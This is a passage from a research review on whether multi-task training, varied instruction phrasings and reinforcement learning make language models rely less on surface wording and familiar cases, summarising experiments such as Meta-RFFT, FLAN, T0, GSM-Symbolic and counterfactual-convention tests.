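But this was a single task, and some of the wording stayed the same. The English version still had an "outer loop", an "inner loop" and steps labelled "one iteration", and the worked answers still recorded when the model entered each loop. The model also trained on 5,000 examples in the new wording before the test. The experiment therefore shows that the benefit remains after the wording changes and the model is retrained. If the model no longer depended on wording, it should also cope when researchers rephrase the rule only at test time.

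### Rules that change with every example

Another reason to doubt that the first stage forces a model to read the rules is that each of the 76 tasks has its own program, which is the same in every example of that task. The tasks are therefore not mutually exclusive, and the model could recognise the coin task from the question and recall what to do without using the program in the prompt.

A second version of the training deals with this. Hu, Kang and colleagues wanted a model that could follow a new program after seeing one worked example in the prompt, with no adaptation stage. They wrote 22 short pieces of code, such as "remove the first number if it is even", and combined them at random to make 100,000 extra training examples, each with its own rule. They also replaced the list names with meaningless strings. In one example, the program applies eight small operations to lists called "ywhm"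 and "erep" in each pass of a loop. The lists start as [3] and [50, 31], and the answer is [53].

Each example has different names and a different program, so a model can't learn in advance what happens to "ywhm" and has to read the rule. These changes are similar to the training in which "dax" and "fep" change meaning between episodes, and they are probably the part of the work that most discourages reliance on surface text.

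The resulting model did far better than the original Qwen model on new LeetCode tasks when both had one worked example in the prompt. It had not trained on these tasks in the first stage, so it could not have learned their programs there. This is better evidence that the model reads the rule than the results with an adaptation stage, in which it sees the same program 5,000 times.

Still, the original Qwen model had no practice in writing such detailed working, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format. The training also combined the random rules with about 310,000 ordinary first-stage examples. Measuring what the random rules contributed would require training a model without them and comparing the two on the same one-example prompts.

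### More tasks, more data or longer examples?

The first stage gives a model three things at once: more tasks, many more examples, and examples up to three times as long as those in adaptation. Models with ordinary RFFT get none of these. In the preprint, Hu, Kang and colleagues don't compare Meta-RFFT with a first stage that has the same amount of data from fewer tasks. Three further versions of the first stage would help to separate the causes:

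| First stage, with 200,000 examples in each case | What success on a new task's long inputs would suggest |
|---|---|
| One task, lengths 1 to 15 | Practice with the format and with longer loops is enough |
| Ten tasks, lengths 1 to 15 | If it matches 76 tasks, the extra variety adds little |
| 76 tasks, lengths 1 to 5 | Variety helps even without longer examples |

The preprint tests data size by stopping the first stage at different points. Longer training helped for a while and then made no further difference, with no sudden late improvement of the kind seen in grokking. All these models trained on the same mixture of tasks, so the test measures the effect of more practice, not of more varied practice.

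The researchers decided when to stop the first stage by how well the model did on inputs of length 31 from the first-stage tasks, which may also have helped. The model didn't learn from these inputs, but the stopping point suited long problems. Models with ordinary RFFT trained for a fixed number of steps instead.

It is also unclear how different the new tasks were from those in the first stage. Eight of the twelve came from LeetCode, as did 66 of the 76 first-stage tasks. Two exercises with different names may need almost the same loop, in which case practice on one would help with the other even without a general skill at following rules. The four number tasks are a better test because none of the first-stage tasks came from the same collection, though the programs for these four also loop through digits.

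### Borrowing length from a related task

The closest experiments to the missing comparison used far fewer tasks. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on short examples of one task together with longer examples of another, then tested them on longer examples of the first task. The tasks involved doing arithmetic, manipulating strings of characters and solving mazes.

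The network could often solve the first task at lengths it had seen only in the second, but only when the two tasks were related. Adding a second task with longer sequences is therefore not enough by itself. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a related task made success more likely but did not guarantee it.

This result counts against the simplest version of the objection about length, that any long examples would have been enough. But it also shows that a network doesn't need dozens of tasks to benefit. The 76 tasks in Meta-RFFT may have helped mainly because a few of them happened to be closely related to each new task and included longer examples. Adding more tasks also makes it more likely that one of them is closely related to the new task, so accuracy could rise with the number of tasks even if variety itself had no effect.

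Cai and colleagues also found that when the ability to handle longer inputs carried over from one task to another, the two tasks tended to use the same attention heads. This suggests that the network used one mechanism for both tasks and had learned from one of them to run it for longer. The evidence is a correlation, though, and the researchers describe it as initial.

This may not be reasoning from rules. A person who can add five-digit numbers doesn't need to practise subtracting longer numbers before adding them. If we took the longer related task out of training, the network would fail on long examples of the first task. By the removal test, its success therefore depends on particular training examples, even though they belong to another task.

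On the other hand, short examples alone may not give a network everything it needs to apply the rule to long ones. A transformer tracks each token's position in the text with a positional encoding. If a network trained from scratch has never seen a token in the fortieth position, it may fail there for that reason alone. Longer examples of another task could train it on those positions. Much of the earlier work on length generalization changed the positional encoding to address this problem, usually for one kind of task, such as addition.

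Missing positions can't be the whole explanation, because longer examples of an unrelated task would also supply them. They are even less likely to explain the results for the Qwen models, which had already been trained on long texts. Cai and colleagues found similar transfer in language models trained on text, and suggest that this training gives a model mechanisms it can reuse in later tasks. If so, ordinary RFFT on a Qwen model is already a kind of multi-task training, and the first stage of Meta-RFFT only adds to it.

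In 2023, Awasthi and Gupta chose the extra tasks deliberately, in a method called task hinting. According to *Extrapolation by Association*, they trained networks to sort lists or add one to a number, together with simpler tasks, and the networks then did better on longer inputs.

Awasthi et al. (2025), in *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks*, use theory to identify extra tasks related to the main one, and train a network on both. This significantly improved performance on much longer inputs for sorting and reversing sequences, which are known to be hard to extend to greater lengths. Someone must first analyse the main task to work out which other tasks would help. Meta-RFFT avoids that analysis by training on a broad collection of tasks, but this leaves it unclear which of them made the difference.

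## Does training on more language tasks reduce reliance on wording?

Training on more language tasks does not reliably reduce reliance on wording. It usually raises a model's scores on new tasks, and it can help the model avoid a shortcut if the training data include some examples where the shortcut fails. But in the experiment that measured sensitivity to wording most directly, adding datasets seldom narrowed the gap in scores between good and bad phrasings, while phrasing each dataset in more ways usually did. Changing the training method doesn't solve the problem by itself, because models can also learn shortcuts from their training data under reinforcement learning.

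### Answering everything with "True"

Hu, Kang and colleagues were right to worry about overfitting to a single task's text. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 13 billion weights, on one task: answering "True" if the first of two sentences implies the second, and "False" otherwise. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of these two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. The fine-tuned model also answered "True" when asked to summarise a news report about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix.

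Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation. Format here means whatever the texts of a task have in common, such as their language, length and punctuation. They also showed that the model learns the format before it learns the task. They shuffled the labels so that "True" and "False" no longer depended on the sentences, leaving only the format to learn. At the start of fine-tuning, the shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction as the real data (a cosine similarity near 1). After 400 steps, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

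If one task ties a model to its format, a second task with a different format might free it. Wang and colleagues tried this by mixing the true-or-false task with translation from English into French. They then tested the model on other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. Trivia scores are the percentage of exact answers, and the other scores measure overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100:

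| Test | Before fine-tuning | True-or-false task only | Both tasks | Both tasks, format stored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 17.58 | 0.15 | 15.76 | 16.99 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 18.83 |
| News summaries | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 4.50 |

Adding the second task seems to have left the model with two formats instead of one. It could answer trivia questions again, but it still did badly at summaries and at translating into German. The only translations it had trained on were into French, so it may have replied in French when asked for German.

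For the last column, Wang and colleagues trained on the same two tasks in two stages. First, they froze the model and trained only a short list of numbers placed before the input, with a separate list for each task. Each list encoded much of its task's format. Then they froze the lists and fine-tuned the model with the matching list still attached. For any task with a different format, they removed the list. The model now translated into German far better than before any fine-tuning, so training on French had helped, but the format had masked the improvement.

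Two tasks are very few, and the model dates from before developers routinely trained language models to follow instructions. But the last two columns come from the same pair of tasks, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference between them.

### More tasks or more wordings?

Instruction tuning takes the idea much further. Developers fine-tune a language model on dozens of tasks, each phrased as an instruction, hoping it will also follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on. Two studies from 2021 varied the number of training tasks and tested the models on kinds of task left out of training.

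Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into twelve groups, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset to train a model they called FLAN. In one experiment, they kept three groups for testing and trained a model with 137 billion weights on one to seven of the others. The average score on the test groups rose with each added group except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off.

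This is good evidence that training on more kinds of task helps with new ones, at least in a large model. In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, instruction tuning worsened performance on new tasks. Wei and colleagues suspect that learning roughly 40 tasks used up these models' capacity. However, the scores are averages over several phrasings of each test, so a model could improve its average and still depend just as much on the phrasing.

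Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, measured how much a model's performance depends on wording. They trained a model called T0, which has 11 billion weights, on prompts that 36 contributors had written in their own styles. They then tested it on each new dataset with several phrasings and recorded the median score and the interquartile range. The median shows how well the model does with a typical phrasing. The interquartile range, or spread, is the gap between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. A model that responded only to a question's meaning should have almost no spread.

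The researchers varied the number of phrasings per dataset and the number of datasets separately:

| Change in the training data | Test datasets where the median rose | Test datasets where the spread narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 phrasing per dataset to an average of 5.7 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 phrasings to 8.0, including altered tasks | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 datasets to 49 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
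| From 49 datasets to 55 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Training on more datasets improved the model's results on every test but did not consistently make it less sensitive to wording. Training on more phrasings usually improved its results and made it less sensitive to wording. These findings count against the claim that a variety of tasks by itself makes a model rely less on wording, but not decisively. The increase from 39 datasets to 55 is modest, and only five test datasets remained for that comparison. Some of the added phrasings also changed the task, for instance by giving the model an answer and asking for a suitable question, so the two kinds of variety overlap.

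Spread can also be misleading. If a model improves with most phrasings but always fails with one, the spread may grow although nothing has got worse, and Webson and colleagues say this happened with one test dataset. A model that can't do a task has hardly any spread. When they tested the original GPT-3 on the true-or-false task about two sentences, nine of the ten phrasings gave roughly chance accuracy, and the spread was only 1.28 percentage points. A narrow spread is therefore a good sign only if the median is well above chance.

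The two studies disagree on some points. Wei and colleagues found that extra phrasings made a negligible difference and that tuning harmed smaller models, whereas Webson and colleagues saw benefits in a model with only 3 billion weights. Webson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement. Their prompts varied more in length and style, and their models had started from a more effective kind of training on text. Neither study tests either explanation directly.

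### What do models learn from instructions?

The model may have scored better on new tasks because it had learned to read instructions. Wei and colleagues tested this by removing the instructions from training. One version of the model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Another saw the name of the dataset in front of each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on new tasks, so the instructions did help.

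A 2023 study by Kung and Peng, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, points the other way. They trained some models on instructions reduced to little more than the allowed answers, and others on worked examples with wrong answers. These models did almost as well on new tasks as models trained on proper instructions.

These findings are compatible because Wei and colleagues' bare inputs did not specify what kind of answer to give, while Kung and Peng's stripped instructions still did. A model that has learned to pick one of the permitted answers will beat one that replies to a yes-or-no question with a paragraph, even if it ignores the rest of the instruction. Part of the benefit of instruction tuning may therefore come from fixing the kind of format problem that Wang and colleagues found. That makes a model more useful, but it isn't evidence that the model works out the answer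 by a rule.

### Many rules, one million examples

In FLAN and T0, adding tasks also meant adding new data. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, kept the amount of data fixed. They trained small transformers from scratch to apply a replacement rule to a string of letters. For example, the rule "aa → bac" turns "caaba" into "cbacba", because the network must replace the first "aa". Every training set had one million examples, but the number of different rules varied. With 100 rules, each rule had 10,000 examples, and with 10,000 rules, each had 100. They then tested the networks only on rules that had not appeared in training.

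Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules always failed the test, however many examples of each rule they had, while those trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports a sharp change at around 400 rules. This threshold resembles those for linear functions and Markov chains.

Networks trained on 10,000 rules or more still handled new rules when some training rules had many more examples than others. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped sharply once the examples were spread unevenly enough, probably because many of the rules had too few examples to make a difference.

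Zhang and colleagues then restricted the rules used in training. In one family of rules, every letter in the strings came several times in a row, as in "aaabbbccc". The other families used strings with a repeating pattern, such as "abcabc", or strings that mirrored themselves. The same method solves the task whatever the letters are: find the left-hand side of the rule and swap it. But networks trained on one highly restricted family failed on rules with less repetition. Training on a mixture of families helped if the families weren't too restricted and there were enough rules. With 500 rules or fewer, the networks never generalised to the less repetitive ones.

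A network trained on hundreds of tasks can therefore still depend on a feature that all of them share, much as networks trained on a narrow range of linear functions did in Goddard and colleagues' experiments.

The advantage of variety also appeared in a pretrained language model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 algebra problems, each of which gave a rule and an expression to apply it to. One rule was

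$$a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$$

and the expression might contain (2*x*+5)² − (3*y*−6)², so the model had to recognise that *a* stands for 2*x*+5 and *b* for 3*y*−6. With the number of problems fixed, training on more rules made the model better at applying new ones, even though it saw fewer examples of each.

More variety did not always improve accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers wanted the model to apply one set of rules accurately, including to expressions more complicated than those in training. They replaced some of the training examples with examples of unrelated rules. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the unrelated rules took up more of the fixed-size training set.

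These experiments separate variety from quantity more cleanly than FLAN or T0 did, but they vary what the instructions ask for and hardly vary the phrasing. Rules such as "aa → bac" always appear in the same notation, so the experiments don't test whether a network that handles a thousand new rules in that notation could also follow "put *bac* in place of the first *aa*".

### Tests that punish a shortcut

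Wording can also provide a shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether training on several tasks protects models from relying on it. In the two tasks they studied, the shortcut is to look for shared words.

The first task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training set, MNLI, a second sentence made up of words from the first generally follows from it, but a test set called HANS includes many pairs where it doesn't. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but does not imply it. The second task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the training set, QQP, questions with the same words usually do. A test set called PAWS includes many pairs that share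 the same words but differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, either on one task or on several datasets from both tasks. The model shared its weights between datasets except for a separate final layer for each. The figures are the percentage of correct answers on the difficult tests:

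| Model | Test | Trained on one dataset | Trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| BERT | PAWS | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa | HANS | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | PAWS | 42.6 | 51.7 |

Training on several datasets helped in three cases out of four and had little effect on ordinary test questions. The exception was RoBERTa on HANS, where a larger version of RoBERTa didn't benefit either. RoBERTa had already trained on about ten times as much text as BERT. Even the improved PAWS scores are close to what guessing between two answers would give.

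Tu and colleagues tested where the gains came from by removing some of the training examples. The QQP training set has 364,000 pairs of questions, but only about 250 pairs use the same words and differ in meaning. When the researchers removed 228 of these counterexamples, BERT's score on PAWS after training on several datasets fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. When they removed 228 pairs at random, it fell only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 similar counterexamples from MNLI, the other task in the mixture, made little difference. BERT scored 44.3%, compared with 45.0% after random removal.

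The benefit of training on several tasks therefore depended mostly on a tiny fraction of the examples for the target task. Tu and colleagues conclude that such training helps a model learn from the few examples that contradict a shortcut, but does not let it go beyond patterns in its training data. They say that without these counterexamples, training on several tasks was only marginally better than training on one. This may understate the remaining benefit, because the single-task model that scored 36.1% was still trained on the counterexamples. A fairer comparison would remove them from both models' training data.

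The scores on HANS fit the same explanation. HANS contains three types of misleading sentence, and 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI belong to one of them. Training on several datasets raised BERT's accuracy on that type from 75.8% to 89.5%. On the other two types, accuracy rose only from 59.1% to 61.9% and from 52.7% to 53.1%.

This does not necessarily mean that the models reasoned from cases. If nearly every pair with the same words also has the same meaning, the training data contain almost no evidence for using meaning rather than word overlap. Removing the counterexamples removes evidence about which rule is right, much as removing a block of sums removed some of the facts needed for column addition. BERT did poorly on PAWS even with the counterexamples in place, which is more worrying.

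The choice of extra task also mattered. Leaving QQP out of the mixture reduced BERT's score on HANS from 68.2% to 63.2%, close to its score after training on MNLI alone, even though two other extra datasets remained. Results varied a good deal between runs, so the exact figure is uncertain. Other changes helped at least as much as extra tasks. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI alone for up to 20 passes through the data and got 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised the score to 74.1%.

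### Shortcuts that spread between tasks

MNLI and QQP have practically the same shortcut, since shared words suggest the answer "yes" in both. Training on both did not strengthen the shortcut, at least for BERT, contrary to the argument about cues that work in every task. The mixture for the paraphrase task included HANS, which contradicts the shortcut, but leaving HANS out lowered the score on PAWS by only 0.6 points. Apparently the extra practice in comparing sentences outweighed the extra support for the shortcut.

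Ziniu Hu and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on spurious correlations in multi-task learning, describe how training on more tasks can instead increase a network's reliance on misleading cues. A shared network has to represent whatever each of its tasks needs, and what one task needs may be a misleading cue for another. Suppose a network learns both to recognise a film's genre from its reviews and to tell positive reviews from negative ones. If most of the horror films in the training set got bad reviews, genre predicts sentiment in that set. A network trained on sentiment alone might never have represented genre clearly. After joint training, the network represents genre well, and the part that judges sentiment can easily use it.

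An additional task can make a shortcut less useful or easier to find. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on what the tasks are, so knowing the number of tasks isn't enough to tell.

### Reinforcement learning on many tasks

The models described so far all learned by imitating supplied answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, puzzles and code, a program can check each answer, so developers can produce new problems without limit. A program that sets problems and checks the answers is called an environment.

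Several groups have built large collections of environments. Two were released in 2025: Reasoning Gym, which has more than a hundred environments, and *RLVE*, which has 400, each of which adjusts the difficulty of its problems to the model's current ability. *RLVE* reports that enlarging the collection consistently improved performance on environments left out of training. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights on all 400 together raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original reinforcement learning instead raised the score by 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computing.

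The result on left-out environments is better evidence that variety helps than the benchmark comparison, which compares 400 new kinds of problem with material the model had already trained on at length. Some of the gain in that comparison may come from novelty or from the adjustable difficulty. Both results are weak evidence about wording, because a program usually writes its problems from the same few sentence templates, and a model could recognise each environment by its template while becoming a better problem solver.

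### Is it the tasks or the method?

Reinforcement learning might also reduce reliance on surface features without any increase in the number of tasks. Chu and colleagues argued this in a 2025 paper whose title begins *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. One of their tasks is a card game where the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved the models' performance with the new values, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse. Both methods used the same game, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference.

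*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) questions whether the training method explains the failure either, and attributes much of it to prompts that never changed during training. As with the unchanging addition program in RFFT, the model can do the training task without using its instructions, so it keeps applying the old card values when the instructions give new ones. With more varied prompts in training, imitation generalised well to new instructions. This agrees with the results for T0, where adding phrasings reduced sensitivity to wording more than adding datasets did.

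Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, show how much such comparisons can depend on the data. They trained models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, using questions about characters in stories. Four of the eight popular datasets they examined had serious shortcuts. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions are about which room something happened in, and choosing the only room mentioned, or the most prominent one, is right 98% of the time. The rest are about containers, and naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. A model using both shortcuts would be 87% accurate without considering what the characters know.

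The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on ExploreToM by three methods, then tested it on that dataset and on another, Hi-ToM:

| Training on ExploreToM | Accuracy on ExploreToM | Accuracy on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Imitation of the correct answers | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 96.1% | 34.0% |

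All three methods produced excellent scores on ExploreToM, the training dataset, but made the model worse on Hi-ToM. A smaller model with 3 billion weights showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, including one reached by a shortcut, so it doesn't discourage a shortcut that nearly always works. Hi-ToM has a serious shortcut of its own, which makes it a poor measure of reasoning, but the drop in scores shows that what the models learned from ExploreToM didn't carry over.

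Imitation has the same weakness in an even simpler setting. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on invented tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10. They labelled 30% of the training examples by the correct rule and 70% by a shortcut, in this case whether the first number was at least 5. After ordinary training, the networks averaged 68.8% accuracy but only 19.4% robustness across three such tasks. This is unsurprising, because where the rule and the shortcut disagreed, most of the training labels matched the shortcut.

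Zhong and colleagues saw a clear difference between methods on datasets where they had found no shortcuts. They trained the same Qwen model on OpenToM, a collection of questions about stories. In one test, they made small edits that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". A model that relies on a story's overall wording tends to miss such a change.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | Edited OpenToM stories | ToMATO, a different dataset |
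|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the correct answers | 83.1% | 66.0% | 56.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, with written reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 70.4% |

Without either kind of training, the model scored 67.5% on ToMATO, so imitation made it worse and reinforcement learning made it slightly better. In another test, the researchers trained models only on questions about what one character thinks, then tested them on questions about what one character thinks another thinks. The model trained by imitation got 65.3% of these right and the one trained by reinforcement learning got 74.3%, though both had scored well above 90% on the simpler questions.

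The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation also depended on written reasoning. When the model learned by reinforcement but had to answer without writing any reasoning, it scored 78.7% on OpenToM, less than with imitation. The imitating model had seen only final answers, so it never practised reasoning in writing. A model that imitated good worked reasoning might do as well as one trained by reinforcement. Zhong and colleagues left out that comparison because someone would have to write the reasoning or generate it with a stronger model, which they consider too costly for a fair comparison.

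Zhong and colleagues' results may also explain a disagreement about whether imitation or reinforcement learning works better on theory-of-mind questions. In 2025, Lu and colleagues had found, using Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, that imitation did better, although both methods soon scored above 90%. Zhong and colleagues also found that imitation beat reasoning-based reinforcement learning on ExploreToM, but reasoning-based reinforcement learning did better on the datasets without known shortcuts.

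None of these comparisons varies both the number of tasks and the training method. To separate their effects, researchers could train four models on the same number of problems, drawn from either one environment or a hundred, and using either imitation or reinforcement learning. All four should be able to write out their reasoning. The researchers could then test the models on reworded versions of familiar problems and on new tasks, to see whether variety reduces reliance on wording or only improves problem solving.

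Theoretical work suggests that the mix of problems within a single task matters too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that reads a starting point and a jumbled list of links forming two chains. The network has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If the links are 3→7, 5→2, 7→1 and 2→8 and the starting point is 3, the answer is 1. The network may write down intermediate points, but training rewards only the final answer.

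Ran-Milo and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward can be enough for the network to learn to follow the links one at a time. Training led it to this direct route even though it could also have reached the right end by wandering back and forth along the chain. The learned procedure also works from starting points further from the end than any in training. These results require that enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. As the share of these easy problems shrinks to nothing, the network hardly changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so learning becomes practically impossible for long chains.

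## Do broadly trained models still depend on familiar cases and phrasing?

Broadly trained language models still depend on familiar cases and phrasing, to widely varying degrees. In 2023, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but got most sums wrong in base 9. The strongest models of 2024 lost little or no accuracy when researchers changed the names and numbers in school maths problems, but adding an irrelevant remark still misled them. All these models trained on far more kinds of task than the networks in the controlled experiments. They also differ in size, training text and training method, so the results don't show what effect the number of tasks had.

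### The same logic under different conventions

Outside researchers can't run the removal test on these models, so they alter a part of the problem that is nearly always the same in ordinary text, such as a convention, and keep the reasoning it requires. A model that applies a general procedure should do about as well on the altered problem, while one that relies on similar cases should do worse.

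Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the conventions of eleven tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. One task used "ThonPy", an invented programming language that is identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. A model might fail such a task only because it misunderstood the new convention, so the researchers also asked easy questions to check this. For base 9, they asked which number comes next after a given one. The figures are GPT-4's percentages of correct answers when told to think step by step:

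| Task | Altered convention | Usual version | Altered version | Easy check on the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a program's result | positions count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects on a map | north and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100.0 |
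| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

In the chess task, GPT-4 always correctly identified where the swapped pieces stood, but its accuracy in judging the moves was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Familiarity seems to explain some of these differences. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16. GPT-4 did better in both than in bases 9 and 11, and worked examples in the prompt helped much more quickly in base 8 than in base 9:

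| Worked examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these bases use letters as extra digits. PaLM-2 did better on the map task with north and south swapped (95%) than with the usual directions (84%). Wu and colleagues point out that some graphing software also flips the vertical axis, so the swapped version may have been familiar.

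However, the drop in base 9 is not clear evidence of case-based reasoning. Column addition in base 9 needs 162 unit rules, and exactly half differ from their base-10 counterparts, because every column that adds up to 9 or more has a different result. Someone who knows the procedure but has memorised only the base-10 facts must work out the half that differ while adding. They would make more mistakes in base 9 even though they reason from rules by Hu and colleagues' definition.

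Results on longer sums also suggest that GPT-4 uses a procedure rather than only recalling answers. Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy fell much more slowly with length in base 10 than in the other bases, and they take this as a sign of memorised answers. But GPT-4 got 83.4% of its four-digit sums right in base 10, and it is unlikely to have seen most of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. In base 9 it got 38.6% of two-digit sums right, 32.2% of three-digit sums and 14.6% of four-digit sums. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per column within each sum, these scores correspond to 62%, 69% and 62% of columns right. This fairly steady accuracy per column looks more like an unreliable procedure than a sudden collapse.

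Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. Most scores on the altered tasks were better than guessing, and models that did well on a usual task tended to do well on its altered version.

### New numbers and a useless remark

A milder change keeps every convention and alters only the details of a story. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, which they gave to 25 models.

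They also made some questions harder. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The harder version adds a third rate and a discount on large bills. They added irrelevant remarks to other questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

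| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers only slightly lowered the scores of the three OpenAI models, and adding two more conditions to the problems did not lower o1-preview's score. The irrelevant remark lowered every model's score, but much less for the stronger models.

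Mirzadeh and colleagues say that new names and numbers lowered the performance of all the models, but o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions than on the 100 originals. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was above the middle of the range for the new versions. One explanation is that some of the originals were in the models' training text. Scores stayed closer to the original scores when the researchers changed only the names than when they changed the numbers, so the models didn't depend heavily on particular names.

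The size of the drop is uncertain, because a score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that the original statistical test was unsuitable, and the drops were not statistically significant under the test they preferred. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this result follows from Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but don't share those assumptions. The agreement between 21 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 questions, which may be slightly easier than the new versions.

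Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much each model's score varied between the 50 versions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But if it had a 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and the actual figure was 3.0. The variation therefore doesn't show that some versions were much easier for the model than others, though it does show that the model could solve a problem with one set of numbers and fail with another.

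The errors caused by irrelevant remarks are stronger evidence that models depend on familiar problems. Nearly every number in a school maths question is there for a reason, so the shortcut of using all the numbers rarely fails in training text. This would explain the error on the kiwi problem. The models that the researchers examined most closely kept making such errors even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. Some models that were worse at ordinary questions did benefit from these examples.

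A few remarks are arguably ambiguous. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably assume it matters.

Training on harder problems didn't help with still harder ones either. After fine-tuning on 10,000 questions with one added condition, Phi-3.5 became slightly better at new questions of that kind but worse at questions with two added conditions.

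### Sentence patterns as cues

Changing the names and numbers in a question leaves most of its phrasing alone. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied phrasing directly by looking at syntactic templates, which are sequences of word types such as adverb, verb, noun. If questions about geography often follow one template and questions about food another, a model might use the template to guess the subject without relying on the question's meaning.

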